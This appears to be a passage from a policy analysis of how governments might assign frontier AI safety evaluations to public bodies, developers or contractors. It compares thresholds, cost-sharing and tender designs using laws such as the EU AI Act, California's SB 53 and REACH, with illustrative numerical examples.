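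Some of the ratings are also crude. Stein and colleagues measured public concern by counting Google News results, and they rated the potential harm to outsiders from securities as low, although bad credit ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. They acknowledge that they didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works well. Their study shows what governments tend to do when the stakes are high, which is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't establish that governments are right to do it.

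The paper's staffing estimates may be more useful. If AI is highly critical, the authors think that having experts probe a single model for dangerous abilities could take 10 to 100 people working for a month. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, so one large evaluation could occupy the entire staff of either organisation. An authority therefore has to ask how many evaluations a party can handle, as well as whether it has the skills.

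### Public bodies in practice

The United States already has a public body that tests models in roughly the way both frameworks recommend. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements with them support testing in classified settings, both of which the bioweapons example needs.

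However, developers take part voluntarily, and the center has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The same article reports that the center lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Public bodies have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for developers. A government can also have disputes with a developer, so financial independence from developers doesn't make it neutral.

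Outsiders may find it hard to judge the government's work too. Thurnherr and colleagues value public bodies partly because they are publicly accountable. Yet the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 and still hadn't released it the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There can be good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret, but secrecy makes it harder to find out whether the tests are any good.

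### Access can undermine independence

Thurnherr and colleagues treat access to a model as part of an evaluator's capability, and consider independence separately. For an outside evaluator, access and independence are hard to separate because the developer that grants access can usually revoke it.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. They also looked at joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published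 record doesn't show Kenya running any of the models. The study's sample is small, and it relied on documents, which may leave out some of what happened.

Their findings bear on Thurnherr and colleagues' suggestion that institutes in countries with leading developers might build and run highly critical evaluations on behalf of institutes elsewhere. This would avoid duplication and make good use of existing access, but the other countries would have to trust results they couldn't reproduce.

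### How much depends on "verifiable"

The memo calls for verifiable evaluations from developers in both examples that involve them. Verifiability is supposed to make the developers' conflict of interest tolerable, so it matters how often their evaluations can be verified.

Suppose a public body could build a sound evaluation for 50 units. A developer could build one for 20, and checking it would cost another 10. Half of the developer's evaluations are unsound, and each unsound one that slips through does 100 units of damage. The developer fixes any fault that the check finds, at its own expense. If the check catches a share *v* of unsound evaluations, the expected cost of using the developer is

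20 + 10 + 0.5 × (1 − *v*) × 100 = 80 − 50*v*.

The developer is the better choice only if *v* is above 60%. If an unsound evaluation would do 1,000 units of damage, *v* has to be above 96%. These numbers are invented, and a developer that expects a good check would probably build fewer unsound evaluations. Still, the more serious the risk, the better the check has to be before the authority can rely on a developer.

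Thurnherr and colleagues say an evaluation is easier to verify if its builder documents it well, it follows existing standards, or other researchers have replicated it. But they rate standardisation as low for their own cyber example and only medium for the uplift study. On those ratings, developers may struggle to produce cyber evaluations that a public body can verify, unless good documentation or replication makes up for the lack of standards.

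Even if a public body could verify a method perfectly, the developer could still misuse it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways for a developer to make a model look less dangerous, such as putting little effort into elicitation, giving outside testers a weaker version, skipping relevant tests and leaving out key results. It treats how governments can prevent this as an open research problem. A requirement to build verifiable evaluations therefore also needs a way to check each run.

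### Choosing among several developers

Suppose there are four developers, and the authority decides that developers should build the uplift study. The memo doesn't specify which one should do it. If the authority requires all four to build one, it may get four nearly identical studies. If it asks them to decide among themselves, each has a reason to wait for another to do it.

Two other frameworks also lack a rule for choosing between two companies of the same type. Stein and colleagues choose among public bodies, auditors appointed by public bodies, auditors selected by developers, and developers themselves. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to study a model's effects on society.

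The memo's criteria could help, since developers differ in their skills, costs and speed. But assigning evaluations by these criteria would penalise skill. If the authority always gives biological evaluations to the developer with the best biologists, and doesn't pay for the work, that developer does more than its share because it hired well. In the earlier four-developer example, the chosen developer would lose 10 units each time. It could avoid this by hiring fewer biologists or understating its ability.

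The authority often can't tell from outside which developer is the most capable. It could base the duty on something easier to observe, such as company size, or pay enough that the capable developers want to come forward.

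## Duties that grow with size or capability

Several laws impose evaluation duties once a developer passes a threshold of computing power or revenue. Duties can also differ by role, with one developer building a method and the others using it and sharing the cost. The EU organises much of its chemical testing this way, but no AI law takes this approach.

### Who has to evaluate, and how well

The EU AI Act reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can also designate other models, based on factors such as their number of users or access to tools. A developer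 whose model exceeds this threshold can argue that the model's abilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Most leading developers meet these duties by signing a code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls on signatories to do a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at chosen points during training and use. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the risks the code covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Under the code, evaluators should have enough staff and computing power, access to versions of the model with few safeguards where security allows, and preferably at least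 twenty business days before release. Signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year face stricter rules. They must assess catastrophic risks, publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they do it, and follow that framework. But SB 53 doesn't set standards for evaluators' time, staff or access to the model. A developer that promises careful elicitation and then skimps on it breaks the law and can be fined, so developers have some reason to promise very little, which may be enough to comply.

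New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen say it is quite similar to SB 53 but requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. The extra detail should leave less room for vague promises. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, which requires audits.

A bill in Congress would divide developers more finely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, with revenue and spending counted over the previous 36 months:

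| Tier | Who is in it | Main evaluation duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework for assessing risks, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did |
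| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether the framework is adequate, with reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks only whether a developer followed its own framework. The top tier is the only one in which someone must evaluate whether the framework itself is good. There is also an odd gap in the lowest tier. A frontier developer must publish the assessments it made under its framework, but the bill requires only large developers to have a framework, so a smaller one could comply by reporting that it made no such assessments.

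The bill may not survive in this form. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

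### What size measures, and what it misses

Computing power has a big advantage as a trigger because nobody needs to evaluate the model to apply it. Developers have to reserve computing power in advance, so they should know before training ends that they will exceed the threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in its account of the AI Act. Careless testing also doesn't change how much computing power the developer used.

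Training compute is a poor measure of danger, though. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call it coarse and add that its relationship to capability changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, below the American thresholds, and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four, below the European one as well. Its developer would then have no duty to test for that capability, even though it would be just as dangerous.

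One remedy is to let the authority revise the threshold, as the EU does. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission has said it could also add further thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its thresholds at least every two years, but would allow only increases. Increases make sense if cheaper hardware brings more and more unremarkable models over the threshold, but better algorithms call for a lower threshold, which the Act would not allow.

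Revenue mostly measures whether a developer can afford the work. A company could spend $4 billion on a very capable model, use it only internally, and have no revenue. It would then fall outside the stricter tier of SB 53 and also outside the "large" tier of the FRONTIER Act, which requires both high spending and revenue.

Toh and Jain rank three ways to estimate a model's ability, from cheapest and least accurate to most expensive and most accurate: computing power, benchmarks, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Their paper is about who should have access to a model, but an authority could use the same order to assign evaluation duties. Every developer above a low threshold of computing power would run a cheap screening test, and those whose models scored high would run the full evaluation. This would catch some efficient models that a high computing threshold would miss. However, developers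 would have a reason to do a poor job of drawing out a model's abilities on the screening test, since a low score would excuse them from the full evaluation, so someone else would probably have to run the screening test.

### What happens near the line

Evaluation costs don't shrink in proportion to the company. At a hypothetical price of $1 million per yearly audit, three audits would take 6% of the revenue of a developer that earned $50 million over three years, and 0.06% of the revenue of one that earned $5 billion. The 6% figure overstates the burden, because a developer that small is in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier only if it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI, and the audits would add at most 0.3% to that spending. Duties that begin at this level fall on companies that are small only in comparison with the largest developers.

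The European code is less certain to exclude small companies, because one could in principle train a model above 10²⁵ operations. Samwald and colleagues therefore say that small and medium-sized firms should have simpler ways to comply, such as exemption from some reporting. Reporting is probably the wrong thing to cut, because it costs less than a proper evaluation, and without it the authority is even less likely to notice a careless evaluation. A small developer would save more if it could use an evaluation method that someone else had built.

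A threshold also gives some developers a reason to stop just below it. Suppose crossing it brings duties that cost 5 units, and the larger model would earn 3 units more than one just under it. The developer releases the smaller model, which is nearly identical but carries none of the duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found this pattern among firms in France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees and unusually many firms have just under 50.

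The leading AI developers are unlikely to stay below a threshold to avoid its duties, since the next model is worth far more to them than the cost of evaluating it. Companies that trail them are more likely to do so. The FRONTIER Act adds duties in several small steps, which reduces what a developer gains by staying below any one threshold. The bill also makes the thresholds harder to evade by counting a company together with its affiliates, and by counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training.

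### When the law binds only one of two linked companies

Often one company trains a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a safety rule applies to only one of the two companies.

In one model, a product has two qualities, safety and performance. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety, with penalties strict enough that nobody ignores it. A general developer and a specialist then agree how to divide the revenue. The general developer builds the technology, and the specialist improves it for a particular use. The main result is that a weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule at all.

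A simplified example with safety alone shows how this can happen. The general developer contributes *g* units of safety at a cost of *g*²/2, and the specialist adds *d* units at a cost of *d*²/2. The product earns *g* + *d*, which the companies split equally. Without a rule, each contributes 1/2, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.375.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below the 1 it already reaches. The general developer can then stop contributing to safety, because it knows that the specialist must supply the whole 0.9 or leave the market. The general developer makes 0.45, more than before. The specialist makes only 0.045, but that is still better than leaving, so it stays and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

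Laufer and colleagues also found that stronger rules on both companies can leave both better off. If the law in the example requires 0.8 from the general developer and 1.6 from the finished product, each company contributes 0.8 and makes 0.48. Each was willing to do more if the other did too, and under the rule each can rely on the other to do so.

The present laws mostly bind the company that trains the large model, so this isn't an argument against them. In the simplified example, imposing a minimum of 0.8 on the general developer alone raises safety from 1 to 1.3. But a compute threshold can occasionally bind the wrong company. Under the FRONTIER Act, one developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and stay exempt. If a second developer then fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the total would pass 10²⁶ and the duties would fall on the second developer alone. The first would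 have less reason to test its model carefully, since its customer would have to do so anyway.

The theory depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the specialist can make up for any safety the general developer leaves out, which may be impossible if the danger lies deep in the original model. The other is that the regulator can see how safe the product is. If the regulator sees only an evaluation report, the specialist might respond to a rule by commissioning a careless evaluation, and actual safety could then fall even further than in the example.

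### Relying on an earlier model's evaluation

The European code also varies duties by how new the risk is. Developers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and they can skip some of the work for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen note that developers don't have to bring in outside evaluators for such a model. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, such a model also doesn't need the full reassessment that a developer's most capable models otherwise get at least every six months.

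The exemption saves a developer a lot of money when it releases a slightly smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already tested. The reference entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the two models are compared on benchmark scores and on features such as architecture, and that developers usually have this information only about their own models. So the exemption mostly spares developers from repeating their own work and does little to let them rely on each other's.

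Reusing an evaluation for similar models can spread the effects of a bad one. In the earlier example, a model with a clean report from a careless test still had an 8.2% chance of being dangerous. If its developer then releases four similar models based on that report, all five may share an undetected danger that benchmark scores won't reveal. The authority should therefore check the first evaluation in such a series most carefully, since the developer may use it many times.

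### One developer builds the method and the others pay

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, bases companies' duties on the quantity of a substance they handle and gives them different roles. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it before selling it, and must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. When several companies register the same substance, they choose a lead registrant, which files the shared data on the substance's hazards. The others refer to that data, and each files its own details, such as how much it makes and for what use.

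The companies must share the costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way, and each pays only for data it needs for its own registration. A company can file some data separately if joining would be disproportionately expensive, reveal commercial secrets, or commit it to data it disagrees with, but it must explain why. Part of the aim is to avoid repeating tests on animals.

REACH deals directly with the free riding described earlier, because a chemical company gains nothing by waiting for someone else to pay for studies. It can't sell a substance without registering it, and it can't rely on other companies' studies without paying its share.

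Suppose six AI developers need a test for the same danger, and the method costs 12 units to build and 2 to run on one model. If each works alone, the total is 6 × (12 + 2) = 84. If a lead evaluator builds the method and all six run it, the total is 12 + 6 × 2 = 24, which saves 60 before the cost of organising the work. In general, with *n* developers and a building cost of *B*, sharing saves (*n* − 1) × *B*, less the cost of organising it. With an equal split, each developer pays 2 towards the method and 2 to run it, or 4 instead of 14. If a seventh developer joins later, it pays about 1.7 for its share of the method, which the first six can divide among themselves as a refund.

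Chemical companies can share test results as well as the method because they sell the same substance. The six AI models differ, so each must be tested separately, and the 12 units for running the tests remain.

No AI law provides for a lead evaluator. The European code comes closest, in an introductory clause where signatories "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", such as sharing evaluation methods. It doesn't make anyone responsible for building a method or paying for it.

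### What a lead evaluator might do badly

Suppose the five other developers each pay the lead a fixed 2 units. If the lead spends 12, it receives 10 and covers the remaining 2, which is its fair share. If it spends only 7 on a poorer method, it makes a profit of 3. If the others instead refund five-sixths of whatever the lead spends, the lead has little reason to do poor work, but it also has little reason to economise, and it may bill them for unrelated work. Itemised accounts, which the EU requires for REACH data, help with inflated bills, but they don't show how much care went into elicitation.

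The authority has to approve the evaluation method itself, because supervision by the other five developers isn't enough. They are paying the lead, and they would certainly object to a method that made its model look safer than theirs, but all six would be happy with a method that was too easy on everyone. Sharing one method makes the authority's job easier. If checking a method properly takes 10 units of resources, the authority needs 60 to check six separate methods and only 10 to check a shared one, so it could check the shared method much more thoroughly.

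Even an honest lead can miss something, and then all six models pass a test they should have failed. Suppose all six have the same dangerous ability, and each method has a 10% chance of a flaw that hides it. Suppose also, for now, that flaws in different methods are independent.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Models wrongly passed, on average | Chance that all six pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate methods | 84 | 0.6 | 1 in a million |
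| One shared method | 24 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Two methods, three developers using each | 36 | 0.6 | 1% |
| Two methods, everyone running both | 48 | 0.06 | 1% |

On average, one shared method lets through no more dangerous models than six separate ones, but it tends to miss them all at once. That leaves a 10% chance that nobody gets a warning, whereas with separate methods somebody almost certainly finds the danger and can warn the other five developers to look again.

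A second method fixes much of this. Having every developer run both costs 48, well below 84, and cuts the average number of models wrongly passed by a factor of ten, because the chance that both methods fail is 1% if they fail independently. That figure is optimistic, since people who build evaluations read the same papers and often know one another. Suppose half of each method's 10% risk comes from mistakes that any team would make. Then all six models wrongly pass about 5% of the time, whether developers use two methods or six. The extra four methods reduce the risk by almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on finding a second team that thinks differently from the first.

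The REACH opt-out suggests that an authority could get a second method without requiring one, by letting a developer that disagrees with the lead build its own. Some developers would use this to choose an easier test, so the authority might still require them to run the shared method as well.

Rotating the lead is another possible safeguard. A new lead has good reason to look for ways the old method favoured its predecessor, and no company has to do the work indefinitely. But each handover loses some expertise, and a new lead has no commercial reason to fix a flaw that helps all six developers. The authority could instead have each developer lead on a different risk, such as biology or cyberattacks. This spreads the work more evenly and lets each team specialise, but each risk is then evaluated with only one method unless someone builds a second.

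Cost-sharing also removes most of the penalty that the best developer faces for its skill when an authority simply assigns it the work, because the lead ends up paying 4, like everyone else. The authority still has to choose a lead and decide whether 12 is a fair price, even though the developers know much more than it does about what the work would cost them.

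## Putting evaluation duties out to tender

An authority can hold a tender, in which parties bid to take on a specified duty for payment. The authority then doesn't have to work out what an evaluation method should cost, because competition gives the bidders a reason to reveal their costs.

### From specification to acceptance

Suppose the authority wants a biological uplift study of a new model. It first writes a specification that sets out how many participants the study needs, which version of the model they will use, how much time experts will spend on elicitation, and what the report must contain. Bidders can't suggest a better design if the authority fixes every detail, but if it leaves the details open, the bids will be for different studies, and the cheapest bid will often come from the bidder that plans to do the least work.

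The authority then decides who may bid. It can require security clearances or experience with similar studies, and exclude anyone with a stake in the result. Stricter conditions leave fewer bidders. Eligible bidders submit a price, usually with a written plan, and the authority awards the contract to one of them. When it receives the report months later, it must accept the work and pay, ask for further work, or reject it.

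The authority will find it difficult to reject work when it can't see how much effort the evaluator made. It can count the participants, but it will struggle to show that the evaluator gave up too early on elicitation.

### What competition reveals about cost

Suppose, for example, that three developers could build the same method, at costs of 4, 6 and 9 units. The authority gives the job to the lowest bidder but pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the first developer wins, receives 6 and makes a profit of 2.

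No developer can do better by bidding something else, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it receives. If the cheapest developer bids 5, it still receives 6. If it bids 7, it loses the job and the profit. If the second developer bids 3 in order to win, it receives 4 for work that costs it 6. Many tenders instead pay winners what they bid. Each bidder then has to guess how far above its cost it can bid and still win, and the job sometimes goes to a developer with higher costs that added a smaller margin.

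The payment can come from a public budget or from the developers themselves, since they will all use the method. The net gains are:

| Who pays the 6 units | Developer with cost 4 (wins) | Developer with cost 6 | Developer with cost 9 | Public budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | +2 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| The two developers that lose | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| All three developers equally | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

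A levy on the losers gives the second developer a reason to bid dishonestly, because its bid sets the price and it pays half of that price. By bidding 5 instead of 6, it cuts its levy from 3 to 2.5. The authority can avoid this by fixing the contributions before the tender and collecting them from every developer, including the winner. The last row of the table assumes that the authority fixed them at 2 each, which happens to raise exactly the amount needed.

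A tender among so few companies is also easy to rig. If the other two developers agree to bid 20, the winner receives 20, and the three can take turns winning.

### When the cheapest bidder is the careless one

So far the three bidders have offered identical work. Suppose instead that two careful evaluators could do the uplift study for 8 and 9 units, and a careless one could do it for 3. All three promise the same study. The careless evaluator wins and receives 8, so the authority pays enough for a careful study but gets a careless one.

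Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, ask how a buyer should choose among sellers when only each seller knows the quality of what it offers and higher quality costs more to supply. An auction then tends to pick the seller with the lowest quality. The buyer could instead approach sellers one at a time with a take-it-or-leave-it price. Roughly, this is better for the buyer than an auction when value rises faster than cost as quality improves, and worse when value rises more slowly.

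In the example, the authority could pick one of the three evaluators at random and offer it 9. Any of them would accept, so the authority has a two-thirds chance of getting a careful one. Its average gain depends on how much careful work is worth:

| Method | Careful work worth 30, careless work worth 4 | Careful work worth 10, careless work worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Auction (the careless evaluator receives 8) | −4 | 1 |
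| Offer of 9 to a random evaluator | 12.3 | 0.7 |

Safety evaluations of serious risks probably belong in the first column, where an auction is worse than buying nothing. But the random offer works only if most candidates are careful, and a price of 9 is very attractive to anyone who can produce a plausible report for 3. If another nine careless evaluators join the candidates, the average gain from the offer falls from 12.3 to about −0.7. The authority would therefore need a way to limit the list of candidates.

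Price competition can also make honest evaluators cut corners. If a study will cost 8 whoever does it, and three honest bidders estimate 5, 7 and 12, the lowest bidder wins and is paid 7, the second-lowest estimate. Once it discovers the true cost, it must either lose 1 unit or do less work than it planned, most likely on elicitation.

### Scoring quality as well as price

Most public buyers of specialised work don't choose on price alone. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analyses tenders in which each bidder offers both a quality *q* and a price *p*, and the buyer picks the highest score,

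*s*(*q*) − *p*,

where *s*(*q*) is the number of points the buyer gives for quality. A bidder does best to raise its quality until one more unit would cost it as much as the points it earns. The buyer can therefore influence the quality on offer through the points it sets. Che finds that the buyer should give slightly fewer points than the quality is really worth to it, because this limits the profit of the bidder that can supply quality most cheaply.

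In one version of the auction, the winner has to deliver a combination of quality and price that matches the second-best score. Suppose careful work earns 20 points and careless work earns 5, and a bid's score is its points minus its price. If everyone bids honestly, the two careful evaluators score 12 and 11, and the careless one scores 2. The evaluator that scored 12 wins and can charge 9, since 20 minus 9 equals the second-best score of 11.

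All of this requires that the buyer can verify quality and enforce the promise. Otherwise, the careless evaluator can claim that its work is worth 20 points and score 17. It then has to match a score of 12, which it appears to do by promising careful work for 8. The result is the same as in the auction on price alone.

The British government scores bids when it buys evaluation work. In July 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) awarded a contract to support the AI Security Institute's research and evaluations on cyberattacks and autonomous AI. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The department received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and chose Rethink Priorities UK. The contract was worth £5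 million, twice the initial estimate.

A 70% weight favours careful evaluators only if the people marking the bids can recognise them. In one common method of marking price, the lowest bid gets full marks and the others get marks in proportion. A careless evaluator that bid 3 would then earn all 20 marks for price, and a careful one that bid 8 would earn 7.5. Other things being equal, the careless evaluator would win if its written plan scored less than 12.5 marks below the careful one's, which a good bid writer might manage.

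In *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, an adviser on EU tenders reports often seeing AI contracts go to the same consultants, who know little about AI but know the paperwork well enough to "win by default". The adviser's company sells help with bids, so it has a reason to stress the importance of paperwork.

### What inspections do to the bids

The possibility of an inspection affects who wins a tender as well as how the winner behaves. Let *q* now be the probability that the authority discovers careless work and refuses to pay for it. A careless evaluator is then paid with probability 1 − *q*, so it must bid at least 3/(1 − *q*) to break even. Once *q* is above 62.5%, that bid exceeds 8, and a careful evaluator wins.

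The authority can't avoid inspections by waiting to see whether harm occurs. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies an agent that can secretly skip a costly safety step. The buyer pays the agent a share of the value of its work, and pays nothing if harm occurs. Suppose the step costs κ and the work is worth at most *R* on average. Without inspections, no such contract will persuade the agent to take the step if the chance of harm from skipping it is below κ/*R*. In the tender example, care costs an extra 5, so if the evaluation is worth 50, harm would have to follow at least 10% of careless evaluations for such a contract to work. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, traceable harm followed only 0.8% of the careless evaluator's clean reports.

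Fallah and Jordan also find that the best contract pays the agent more when the safety step costs more. A well-paid agent has more to lose if an inspection catches it skipping the step, so the buyer may not need to inspect more often. A tender weakens this deterrent by pushing payments down towards cost.

To save money, the authority could read every report and repeat tests only when something looks wrong. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) analyses two-stage checks of this kind for buyers of AI-generated text who can't see which model the seller used. In one example, the first check is uninformative, so the buyer needs the expensive check every time, and its cost uses up the entire gain from the deal. An authority that receives mostly clean reports may be close to that position.

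### Negotiating with one supplier

A buyer can also skip the tender and negotiate with a supplier it trusts. *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) studies private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Buyers negotiated almost half of them, and did so more often when the project was complex. The paper argues that auctions do poorly when the buyer can't specify the work fully in advance or when few bidders are available. An auction also discourages contractors from pointing out problems with the design before the buyer has chosen a contractor.

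Safety evaluations fit this description well. The evaluators who might bid for an exercise are the people most likely to notice that it is too easy, and it is best to hear this from them before signing the contract. But the building study shows what private buyers chose, which is only indirect evidence about what works for a public authority. Public officials who pick their own suppliers can favour friends. Negotiation also relies partly on reputation, which is probably more informative in construction than in safety evaluation, because owners eventually discover a building's defects.

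The UK's institute has used this approach too. In January 2024 it hired Pattern Labs for cyber evaluation and advice through a direct award, without a competition. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of contracts, lists an original value of £195,434 and an amended value of £293,151, which is 50% higher. The increase suggests that the scope of such work is hard to settle in advance.

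### The European AI Office's tender

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has put a large package of evaluation work out to tender. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives a total value of €9.08 million, in six lots that organisations could bid for separately. The tender adviser's post lists the value of each:

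| Lot | Subject | Value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.80 |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | 2.00 |
| 3 | Loss of control | 1.80 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | 1.20 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 |

For each of the first five lots, the contractor helps the AI Office model the risk and set thresholds, builds new evaluations, adapts public ones, and briefs the office on new developments. It also carries out complex evaluations on demand, including uplift studies. The European Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* specifies that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to fit their models to the tests. But it also prevents outside researchers from finding faults in the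 tests, so the AI Office has to be good at finding them itself.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the first lot, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar evaluations from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). FAR.AI will also test models as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

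Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of the office's staff work in its AI safety unit. Many of its technical staff specialise in cybersecurity, so the office may be better able to judge work on cyberattacks than on biology.

The European Commission's contractor for sociotechnical risks is Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice. It works with a Dutch research institute, several smaller firms and academics from Leiden and Oxford, and its project runs to the end of 2028. These two awards only partly support the adviser's complaint about consultants, because Technopolis had relevant experience and specialist partners, and AI safety organisations won the other award.

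The budget limits how much testing the AI Office can buy. The first lot pays €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year for six organisations, which has to cover workshops, new tools and briefings as well as any large studies. The schedule is also slow for a fast-moving field. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and the sociotechnical project started the following January. The contracts at least let the AI Office order evaluations as new models appear, without a new tender for each one.

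### An auction of broadband duties

The United States tried a much larger auction of duties in 2020. Internet companies bid for subsidies to connect rural homes and businesses, and the winners had to build the networks. According to the Benton Institute's *New Dataset Reveals Impact of RDOF Defaults on Each State* (2025), the program aimed to reach places without broadband and to spend as little federal money as possible. The auction favoured companies that asked for the smallest subsidies, and it also gave priority to faster networks with shorter delays, so it was a kind of scoring auction.

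The bidding ended in November 2020 with $9.2 billion going to 180 winners (USAC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*). The government had made $16 billion available, so the auction seemed to have saved a lot of money. The winners promised to serve about 5.2 million locations, and the cable company Charter took on just over a million of them (Next TV's *FCC Authorizes First $311M in RDOF Funding*).

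The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which ran the auction, fully vetted the companies only after they had won. Winners could pass bids to related companies, so the FCC had to review 417 applicants. Broadband Breakfast's *A Troubled Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Program Comes Due* (2025) recounts that the FCC found some of the biggest winners weren't qualified. In August 2022 it rejected LTD Broadband and SpaceX's satellite service Starlink, which had together won about $2.2 billion, because they hadn't convinced it that they could deliver what they promised.

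Other companies passed the review and then gave up some of their locations. By February 2025, rejections and withdrawals had reached $3.3 billion, or 36% of the money awarded, and 1.9 million locations had lost their promised service, according to Fierce Network. In June, Lumen gave up more than 41,000 additional locations (Broadband Breakfast's *Lumen Defaults on More Than 41,000 RDOF Locations* (2025)).

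Companies that default face a financial penalty under the FCC's rules, but the penalty doesn't connect anyone to the internet. A failed award can also keep locations from getting other funding. When Commnet gave up 785 locations in Colorado, it told the FCC 20 days too late for them to qualify automatically for another federal program, and Broadband Breakfast's *Hundreds of Defaulted Colorado RDOF Locations May Be Ineligible for BEAD* (2025) reports that they might not get that money. An authority that awards an evaluation to one party could cause a similar gap, because others will assume that someone is already doing the work.

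The authority should vet bidders before the auction. This costs more, since it has to examine losers as well as winners, but it prevents an unqualified bidder from underbidding a qualified one with a price at which it could never have done the work.

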